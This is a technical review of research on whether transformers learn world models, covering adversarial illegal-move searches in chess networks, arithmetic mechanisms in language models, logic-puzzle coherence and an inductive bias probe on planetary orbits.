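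Their main argument for a world model is that different models arrive at similar representations. They fed the same games to two models, fitted a linear map from one model's final activations to the other's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. For Bart and Mistral trained on synthetic games, the similarity reached 97.2%. However, these models had trained on only 20,000 games, and Bart still chose illegal moves 32% of the time and Mistral 34%. Two models can evidently have very similar representations while both are often wrong about the game. The similarity might come from shared rules of thumb, or just from both models keeping track of how many moves have been played.

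### Searching for an illegal reply

None of these tests looks for a network's worst positions, which is what Balogh and Jelasity do for chess. They ask whether a network is sound. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a game s, and m(s) the move that the network chooses. The network is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal game s that is not yet over.

Even the model that drives round the three-corner town in a one-way loop is sound. But a single counterexample is enough to refute soundness.

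To find counterexamples, an adversary plays White and the network plays Black. The adversary may make only legal moves, and it succeeds if the network's reply is illegal. Each match starts from the first ten moves of a game in the network's training data, and there are 1,000 such openings per network. Balogh and Jelasity compare five ways of choosing White's moves:

- Own move: the legal move that the network itself considers most likely.
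- Random: any legal move.
- Detour: the legal move that the network considers least likely, as in the adversarial taxi test.
- Board attack: the move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate.
- Illegal-move search: the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The last of these examines every legal move a and picks the one that maximises

max M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b,

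where M is the probability that the network assigns.

The researchers trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six data sets and four training objectives. Three data sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, respectively. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

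Judged by ordinary accuracy, the networks with the most data look excellent. Trained in the usual way, the network with 10 million random games chooses a legal move 99.86% of the time on unseen games, and the Lichess network 99.85%. Under attack they look very different. The table gives the share of matches in which each adversary succeeded, with the last column starting from 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening:

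| White's moves | 10 million random games | Lichess | Lichess, unfamiliar opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own move | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Detour | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Board attack | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Illegal-move search | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

None of the 24 networks is sound. The network trained on 10 million random games chooses an illegal move in 17.2% of matches when White follows the network's own preferences, and in 97.2% under the illegal-move search. Some failures are expected even at 99.86% accuracy, since a random game has about 97 moves and, if errors were independent, about one game in eight would contain an illegal choice.

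The 0.972 includes cases where the network wrongly declares the game over, which also count as illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 0.502 of the successes to this error and 0.445 to illegal moves. In the same breakdown, illegal moves account for only 0.060 when White follows the network's preferences. The search makes illegal moves about seven times as common, but it provokes them in fewer than half the matches.

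Detours are a weak test by comparison. They expose errors about as often as random moves do, or less often, probably because most moves to which the network assigns low probability are effectively random with respect to its predictions. A network that passes the detour test, such as the synthetic Othello network, may still have errors that a serious search would find.

### What the training changed

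More data consistently made the networks more robust, though the success rate of the strongest attack only partly reflects this. For networks trained in the usual way on random games, the rate fell only from 0.996 with 500,000 games to 0.972 with 10 million, but the average number of moves the attack needed rose from 21 to about 52.

Every attack except following the network's own moves works less well on the Lichess network than on the random-game network, which seems to contradict the finding that random data produce better world models. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network was only good at steering games back to familiar positions. The results from unfamiliar openings support this, since the illegal-move search succeeded in 67% of matches after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60.

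Even so, the Lichess network handles random opponents far better than the championship Othello network handles detours. The amount of data may explain much of the difference, since the chess network trained on only 500,000 high-quality games failed against random moves in 82% of matches. If the same is true in Othello, the championship network's performance collapsed partly because its training set was small and partly because it was trained on expert play.

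Balogh and Jelasity also tried an alternative objective, designed to teach the rules directly, that trains a network to give equal probability to every legal next token, whichever move the player made. The Lichess network trained this way chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on unseen games, but it made an illegal move in 91% of matches against random opponents, up from 11%.

The lengths of the matches make this less paradoxical. Matches against random moves lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening with ordinary training and 132 with the alternative. A network that imitates human players probably checkmates a random opponent fairly quickly, which ends the match before the network can make a mistake. A network with no preference among legal moves prolongs the game towards 150 moves, the longest in the training data, and beyond that point these networks suddenly become very unreliable.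 The number of moves before failure is a fairer measure. For the networks trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move search took about 52 moves on average with ordinary training and 81 with the alternative.

Balogh and Jelasity see the collapse after 150 moves as evidence that the networks have no abstract board independent of the game's length, but the networks' GPT-2 design may be the cause. It learns a separate list of numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusted the lists for places it didn't reach. When the researchers repeated the study with 24 networks of the LLaMA design, which handles place in the sequence differently, some could still play legal moves after move 150. But the LLaMA networks were even less sound overall, so the other failures are not limited to one design.

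Among the most common illegal moves in every network were attempts to move a piece that can't move, for instance because it is blocked or because the king is in check and the piece can't help. A network could make this error because it has the wrong board or because it misapplies the rules to the right one. Moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece would clearly show that it had the wrong board. In the random-walk taxi model, by contrast, most of the errors came from losing track of the taxi's position.

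### Boards that the chess networks may not use

Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to decode the board position from each network's last layer. They concluded from several pieces of evidence that, in most of the networks, the decoded position has no causal role in predicting moves.

The board attack reliably makes the probe less accurate, but in the network trained on 10 million random games, it causes fewer illegal moves than random play does. Of the illegal moves that network made under the attack, 86% were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded.

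Some networks were also trained to predict the board along with the moves. In the network trained on 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to practically 100%. It did not make the network sounder, since the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of matches.

Finally, they computed two directions in activation space, the one that would most improve the move prediction and the one that would most improve the decoded board. The cosine between them averaged between 0 and 0.034, so they are almost at right angles. They are about as unrelated as two random directions, whose cosine in 768 dimensions typically has a size of about 0.036.

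In Othello, by contrast, editing the decoded board changes the model's moves. The most important difference is probably which layer the researchers examined. After a transformer's last layer, only a linear step remains to convert the activations into scores for tokens. Whether a rook can reach a square depends on a combination of facts, namely where the rook is and whether the squares in between are empty, and a linear step can't test for combinations. A network that works out legal moves from a board has to do so before the last layer ends, so a board that is still readable there may be left over from earlier work. The Othello edits worked because later layers still had to compute the moves.

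In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in small Othello networks, with as few as one layer and one attention head. They edited the networks' internal representation of the board and confirmed that it influences the predicted moves. Their experiments also indicate that the board can be readable in a layer without affecting the prediction, and that deeper networks start to use it about halfway through their layers.

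The labels may also matter. The chess probes were trained to classify pieces as white or black rather than "mine" or "yours", so they may have found directions that differ from the ones the network uses. Timing may matter too, because the network writes each move as two tokens, a starting square and a destination, and the probes read the board only after both. They can't show what the network represents after it has written the starting square but before it writes the destination.

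These differences weaken the conclusion about causation, because Balogh and Jelasity never edited any activations. They don't account for the finding that 86% of illegal moves conflict with the decoded board. That finding suggests that the networks often represent roughly the right position and still get the legal moves wrong, which can happen even if the board guides most of their ordinary moves. The direct test would be to edit the board in the middle layers of one of the 24 networks, using the labels "mine" and "yours", and see whether its moves change to match.

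## Arithmetic and logic puzzles in large language models

The taxi and board-game networks were each trained only on data about one small world, whereas large language models learn arithmetic incidentally, from general text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four such models answer short sums. They concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics, rather than memorising the answers or following a procedure like the one children learn. Othello-GPT seems to work in much the same way.

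### Finding the part that does sums

The researchers worked mainly with Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that reads any number below 1,000 as a single token. It reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and has to produce the answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

To find out which components matter, the researchers ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the model more likely to answer 38 and less likely to answer 158, that component was helping to determine the answer. They repeated this for each component, using only problems the model got right.

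The few attention heads that matter each copy one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position. Blocks of neurons at that position then compute the answer. A linear probe can't recover the answer there until layer 16 of 32, so the later blocks must be producing it.

The researchers then replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, and the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. This figure measures the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring answer, rather than the share of sums the circuit gets right, since the correct answer could score highly and still come second.

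Very few of the neurons are necessary. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each operator, which makes 3,200 over the 16 later layers. The researchers plotted how strongly each one responds to every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns:

| Kind of rule | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number in the sum, or the answer, lies in an interval | the answer is between 150 and 180 |
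| Remainder | one of them leaves a certain remainder | the answer is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | one of them has certain digits | the tens digit of the answer is 5 |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same | in subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
| Several results (division only) | the answer is one of a few values | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Ninety-one percent of the important neurons fit at least one of these categories. The standard was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if the rule applied to 60% of the sums that activated it most.

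### How partial rules pick out 158

Two of the published rules apply to 226 − 68. One neuron responds when the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. The even first number says nothing about the answer by itself, but together with an even second number it implies that the answer is even. Suppose that two more rules of the same kinds also apply, one for answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and one for answers with 5 as their tens digit. If each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it, the scores are:

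| Possible answer | 150–180 | Even | Remainder 3 | Tens digit 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, and no single rule is enough to identify it. Without the range rule, 58, 258, 358 and every other number ending in 58 would also fit. If the tens-digit rule were removed instead, 168 and 178 would also fit.

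A neuron can respond to the range of the answer before the model has worked out the answer, because this requires only a rough difference. If the neuron's input rises with the first number and falls with the second, the input will be about the same for 226 − 68 as for 230 − 70, which is precise enough to place the answer near 160. A neuron that applies a rule about the answer is therefore doing part of the subtraction.

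### Removing rules

If the rules produce the answers, removing one kind of rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on the relevant sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The drop is only partial because several other rules still favour the correct answer and many neurons don't respond to all the sums they should.

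For each sum, they also removed neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the sums the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

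To see when the rules appear, the researchers examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 of its training to the end at step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually. At every stage, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. But Pythia's history may not be typical of a model that has learned arithmetic well, because even fully trained it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B.

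*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes training differently, arguing that next-token prediction can organise a network's activations into something that "functionally resembles a computation procedure". Part of its evidence is that a classifier can separate the correct digit from other tokens increasingly clearly as training goes on. This evidence doesn't favour either account, because a growing bag of heuristics would have the same effect.

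### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers, and arrived at something that looks much more like an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and

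cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. The pair with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the pair with T = 2 gives whether the number is odd or even. As a increases, the position moves around each circle while the linear part grows, and together they trace a helix.

With this representation, a model can add by rotating the clocks. To compute 95 + 63, it would turn the T = 10 clock 3 steps, from 5 to 8. The T = 5 clock would turn from 0 to 3, the T = 2 clock from 1 to 0, and the T = 100 clock from 95 past the top to 58. Both 58 and 158 fit these clock positions, and the linear part distinguishes them.

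To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the activations for a number with the closest point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, inserting the full activations for the right number into a different sum raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix alone and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the activations with as many dimensions (a principal component analysis). The helix did nearly as well for subtracting 23 from a number, but it was worse than the general summary for multiplying by 1.5, so the activations probably contain other structure.

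In GPT-J the computation seems to have three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle layers combine the two helices. They suspect that the neurons carry out identities such as

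cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they never found this calculation in the network.

### One mechanism or two?

The two accounts overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input of each important GPT-J neuron with a straight line plus waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, in the two numbers and their sum. A neuron dominated by a wave of period 10 that peaks at 8 responds most when the sum ends in 8, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit pattern. A neuron dominated by the straight line responds above or below some size, which gives one of the two limits in a range rule. In this sense, the heuristics describe how individual neurons respond to the helix.

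Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. They disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about what happens between reading the two numbers and producing the answer. In a pure bag of heuristics, each neuron responds directly to the two numbers by promoting a set of answers. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, the network first represents the sum in one place, and all later neurons use that representation.

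The best evidence on this comes from inserting a helix for one sum while the model processes another. In GPT-J, this strongly raises the score of the inserted sum. At some layers, a nine-number description of the helix works better than a general 27-number summary. I think the two accounts describe one mechanism at two levels for sums below 100 in GPT-J, and the shared middle stage makes "algorithm" a reasonable name for it. The case is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has less influence. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that rotation could be one of several methods working together.

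Even in GPT-J, the procedure may cover only a limited range of numbers. The model's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. It got 80.5% of sums right in one study, which used numbers below 100 and added some instructions, but only 23% in the other, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions.

### What incoherence means for a sum

A taxi model can lose track of where the taxi is, but an arithmetic problem has no hidden position to track because the prompt contains both numbers. A language model's answers instead imply a table of results, which is incoherent if its entries contradict each other. This happens, for example, if 226 + 68 and 68 + 226 give different answers, or if adding 68 to the model's answer for 226 − 68 doesn't give 226.

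Accuracy and coherence are much more closely linked for a table than for taxi routes, because a table without errors can't contradict itself and a few scattered errors almost certainly make it do so.

One can still adapt the idea behind the compression test by giving a model the same calculation in different forms and checking whether its answers agree. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as stories. It must therefore have been right in code and wrong in the story for at least 31.6% of the pairs of numbers, so its answer depended on the form of the question.

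The inconsistency does not seem to come from separate mechanisms for each form. The researchers ranked the neurons by importance for each form and found a shared core, with the greatest overlap at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged performance in all three forms. When the model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

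Naganna and colleagues correctly conclude that the failures come from different activations of one shared circuit, but this doesn't show where the error began. The copied neuron activations come from a run that has already computed the right answer, and they promote that answer. The edit would therefore correct the answer even if the model had encoded the story wrongly in its early layers and then subtracted the wrong numbers correctly.

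The shared neurons' roles are also less consistent across the three forms of the question than the paper's summary implies. On average, only 30.6% of these neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three forms. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping categories averaged 0.64 out of 1. So the model largely reuses the same neurons, but many of them follow somewhat different rules depending on the form.

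### When a set of rules is an algorithm

A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 300 would have 90,601 entries, far more than 3,200 neurons could store one by one, so the rules generalise. The narrowness of each rule does not by itself determine whether the rules together form an algorithm, as remainders show.

A network could subtract using 31 rules, one for each possible remainder when a number is divided by 7, 11 or 13 (7 + 11 + 13 = 31). For 226 − 68, the remainders are 2, 6 and 5 for 226, and 5, 2 and 3 for 68. Subtracting each pair, and adding 7 to the first result because it is negative, gives 4, 4 and 2. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with these remainders is 158, because the pattern of remainders doesn't repeat until 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. Each rule would favour dozens of wrong answers, but together the rules would always give the right answer within that range.

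These 31 rules are an algorithm because each applies whenever it should and one short description generates them all. Llama3-8B's rules clearly don't always apply when they should, since many of its neurons miss cases that their rules cover. It is less clear whether one short description generates all of its rules. The helix might be that description for the periodic rules, but it may not explain the rest.

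An algorithm can also work only for a limited range of numbers. The 31 rules can't distinguish 0 from 1,001, whereas long addition works for numbers of any length because it applies the same few rules to each column in turn. Like Othello-GPT, a model that answers in a single pass has too few layers to repeat a step indefinitely. Sums whose answers take many tokens are a fairer test of whether a model has learned a repeatable procedure.

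Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models on 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Accuracy fell substantially for all the models as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code and usually did.

Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as though one had shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10. For example, it might answer 20 instead of 30 for 11 + 19.

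These errors look like slips in long addition, which suggests that the models follow something like a column-by-column procedure. But in exact long addition, a column that adds up to 10 is no harder than one that adds up to 15. If errors cluster where a column's sum is close to 10, a plausible reason is that the models carry based on a rough estimate of the sum, as a range rule would.

The close carry errors were largely consistent with independent mistakes. If each close carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them has no such errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries, and even with p = 0.02 about a third of such sums would go wrong. The misalignments have a different source, at least in GPT-5, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits and was noticeably more accurate when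 the length was a multiple of three.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The study also covered only answers, so it can't show whether the larger models use the heuristics found in Llama.

### Seating puzzles

Logic puzzles are closer to the taxi rides, because each new statement changes a state that the model has to track. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles in which three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats. The statements have the form "A is sitting in seat 1" or "B is two seats away from C". The state is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible, and a new statement is legal if it is consistent with at least one of them.

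Different statements can lead to the same state. "B is sitting in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" both leave the same two arrangements, ABC and CBA. A model that tracks the arrangements should accept the same further statements after either one. It should allow "A is sitting in seat 1", for instance, but not "A is sitting in seat 2".

The researchers tested eight language models in 2024. They first asked each to solve puzzles with enough statements to fix the whole arrangement, and then ran the compression and distinction tests. These are the results for six of them:

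| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but when given two descriptions of the same situation, it judged further statements differently in about four out of five cases. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on compression, but their table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 53%. GPT-3.5 solved fewer puzzles than GPT-4 but scored higher on compression. Its low recall suggests that it made fewer distinctions of any kind, which may explain the higher score.

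The gap between GPT-4's perfect accuracy and its low score is partly due to the difference between the two tasks. Solving a fully specified puzzle requires finding the one arrangement that fits, while judging whether a statement is still possible requires considering every remaining arrangement, which is harder when there are several. As with the taxi routes, a pair fails if there is a single disagreement, so the low score doesn't mean that most of GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent.

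No one appears to have published a repeat of this test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether they are still incoherent in this sense. GPT-4's score should not be used in place of theirs.

Related tests give only indirect evidence. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the best model tested, GPT-oss-120B, solved 69% of the reasoning puzzles, and all the models struggled with seating arrangements. The models often placed the first few people correctly and then broke an earlier condition when placing a later one. One would expect this kind of mistake from a model that doesn't keep track of all the remaining arrangements, but the benchmark measures only whether the final answer is right.

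*Theory of Space* (2026) proposes more relevant measures, in which models report a map as they explore an environment. It scores the map's accuracy separately from how accurately the models track their own position, and checks whether the newest local observations agree with the overall map. Scoring the taxi models' maps and position tracking separately would address Beckmann and colleagues' objection that a model can appear to have a bad map when it has only lost track of its position.

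### Maps learned from the prompt

A general-purpose model can't learn every environment during training, so it also matters whether it can form a usable map from its prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with grids of 16 or 25 unrelated words. The prompt contained a random walk between neighbouring words, like the random taxi walks but on a grid that the model wasn't trained on.

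Earlier work had found that a model's activations come to reflect such a grid, and Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for four open models (OLMo 2 and three versions of Gemma 3). With a long enough walk, words that were neighbours on the grid moved closer together in activation space. All four models could also continue the walk correctly.

The maps were surprisingly hard to use for anything else. Performance fell sharply when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to continue it in its reply, with a few formatting tokens in between. The activations reflected the grid just as well as before, so the models had still learned it.

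In a second task, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two steps below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the best accuracy was around 40%. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%. Those models could follow the rule but struggled to apply it to a grid inferred from a walk. The words' activations also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

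The taxi model trained on shortest paths had a similar problem. A probe could find its position, but editing that position had limited effect on its turns. But the training data can't be the whole explanation here, because the walk in the prompt was random.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the second task to leading commercial models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better, perhaps because they could write down parts of the grid instead of relying on their activations alone, but they still could not use the new structure reliably.

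## Planetary orbits and transfer to new tasks

The language models that Lepori and colleagues studied could continue a walk on a grid but struggled to use the grid for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general test of this kind of transfer. Its main example is planetary orbits. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to other problems. The paper tests whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's law.

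### Generalising by state

The usual way to adapt a trained network to a new task is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of labelled examples. A hundred examples don't determine the right answer for every other input, so the network's predictions for the rest depend on its inductive bias, meaning which inputs it tends to treat as alike. If the network has learned the states of a world, it should treat inputs as alike when they lead to the same state.

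The inductive bias probe tests this with invented tasks. (Despite its name, it doesn't read activations.) In the simplest version, the researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences. They then record its predictions for other sequences and start again from the original network with new labels. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's prediction. The two scores are

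respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

where the probabilities are averages over many tasks.

Take four rides in the three-corner town. "E, N" and "NE" end at C, while "E" and "NE, S" end at B. Suppose that a network ignores the last turn of "NE, S" and treats the ride as ending at C. With two corners there are four possible tasks, and the network predicts:

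| Labels | "E, N" (at C) | "NE" (at C) | "E" (at B) | "NE, S" (at B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0, C = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0, C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 1, C = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B = 1, C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rides to C get the same prediction in all four tasks, but the two rides to B get the same prediction in only two. The score for respecting state is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Rides to different corners get different predictions in only 4 of 16 comparisons, so the score for distinguishing state is 0.25. A perfect network would score 1 for respecting state and 0.5 for distinguishing it, because two corners with random labels share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect network gets 1 on both.

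As with the compression and distinction tests, neither score means much by itself. A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect score for respecting state, and one that answers 0 or 1 at random for each ride distinguishes states as well as a perfect network does.

Planetary orbits have a continuous range of states, so requiring exact agreement is too strict. The test instead compares the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. Both are fine-tuned on the same tasks, and the test checks whether pairs of inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle also get similar predictions from the network.

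### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and used the bins as tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position.

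The transformer's predictions for new solar systems have an R² above 0.9999, so they account for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. One step ahead, its squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating a planet's last position, which is itself a good guess at that range. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error is about 1,000 times smaller.

The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. It used 100 tasks with 100 examples each, in which the answer was a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

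They then tried a task that a physicist would recognise. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of test data, which the researchers call galaxies, it found five different laws:

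| Sample | Fitted law: F is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

When the researchers repeated the procedure with an oracle that averages the forces at the two most similar known states, they recovered Newton's law on all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table supports a weaker claim, because all five samples come from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. The network computed the same function each time, and only the fitted formula changed. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The second is practically a constant if m₁ is in solar masses, since no simulated planet exceeds a thousandth of a solar mass. Symbolic regression produces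 formulas like these when no short formula fits the data well. The network's force predictions may come from many local rules, but they could also be inaccurate.

### Can an orbit reveal the masses?

A more basic problem is that part of Newton's formula may be impossible to learn from the training data. The acceleration of a planet around a fixed star is

d²**r**/dt² = −GM **r**/|**r**|³,

where **r** is the planet's position and M is the star's mass. The planet's own mass is absent, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to accelerate. The main simulations left out the pull of planets on each other, and the stars barely moved. A planet's path therefore reveals the mass of its star but almost nothing about its own, which varied by a factor of 10,000. No predictor, however good, could have worked out the strength of the force from positions alone.

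The researchers partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. One point per orbit is enough in principle, because Fr² stays the same throughout an orbit. But the network would have to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits during fine-tuning, whereas the oracle received the masses as input. This makes the comparison unfair and the five strange laws weaker evidence than they look.

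Two other results are harder to dismiss. In the solar-system test, the researchers divided the forces in each orbit by the largest one, so both masses cancel, leaving only the direction to the Sun and the ratio r²(min)/r². The predictions were still poor. The researchers then trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses that both circle their common centre of mass. The ratio of their distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total mass. This network did about as badly on the inductive bias probe. Its fitted law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least increases with one mass and decreases with distance.

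An appendix describes a small experiment with three general-purpose reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its star, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. In the published example, multiplying two of the given values by the squared distance, r², gives about 0.0212 both times, so a solver who guessed the inverse-square law could have calculated the missing values as 0.0212/r². Across five solar systems, most of the models' answers were poor. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team is asking only whether models have made the leap to world models so far, not whether they can.

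### Lattices, Othello and legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two worlds with finitely many states, where hidden masses can't be an issue. One is Othello. The other, which they call a lattice, is a line of up to five positions where an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. They trained five kinds of network on each world: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and two more recent designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). All but the transformer keep a running memory that they update with each item in a sequence. The networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

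The table gives the probe's scores for the five-position line and for Othello. The first number in each cell is for a network fine-tuned from random parameters, and the second is for one that was first trained to predict sequences.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
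| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, learning to predict moves clearly helped, although scores fell with more positions. The transformer did worst. Its Othello scores are surprising because they suggest that learning to predict 20 million games left it with a weaker bias towards the board than it had with random parameters.

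That is hard to reconcile with how well the same networks learned real properties of the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to predict which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. The transformer's accuracy on the first task rose from 75% with random parameters to 96% after learning to predict moves, and Mamba-2's rose from 82% to 97%. So the networks had learned something about the board that transferred to new tasks, even where the probe's scores had not improved.

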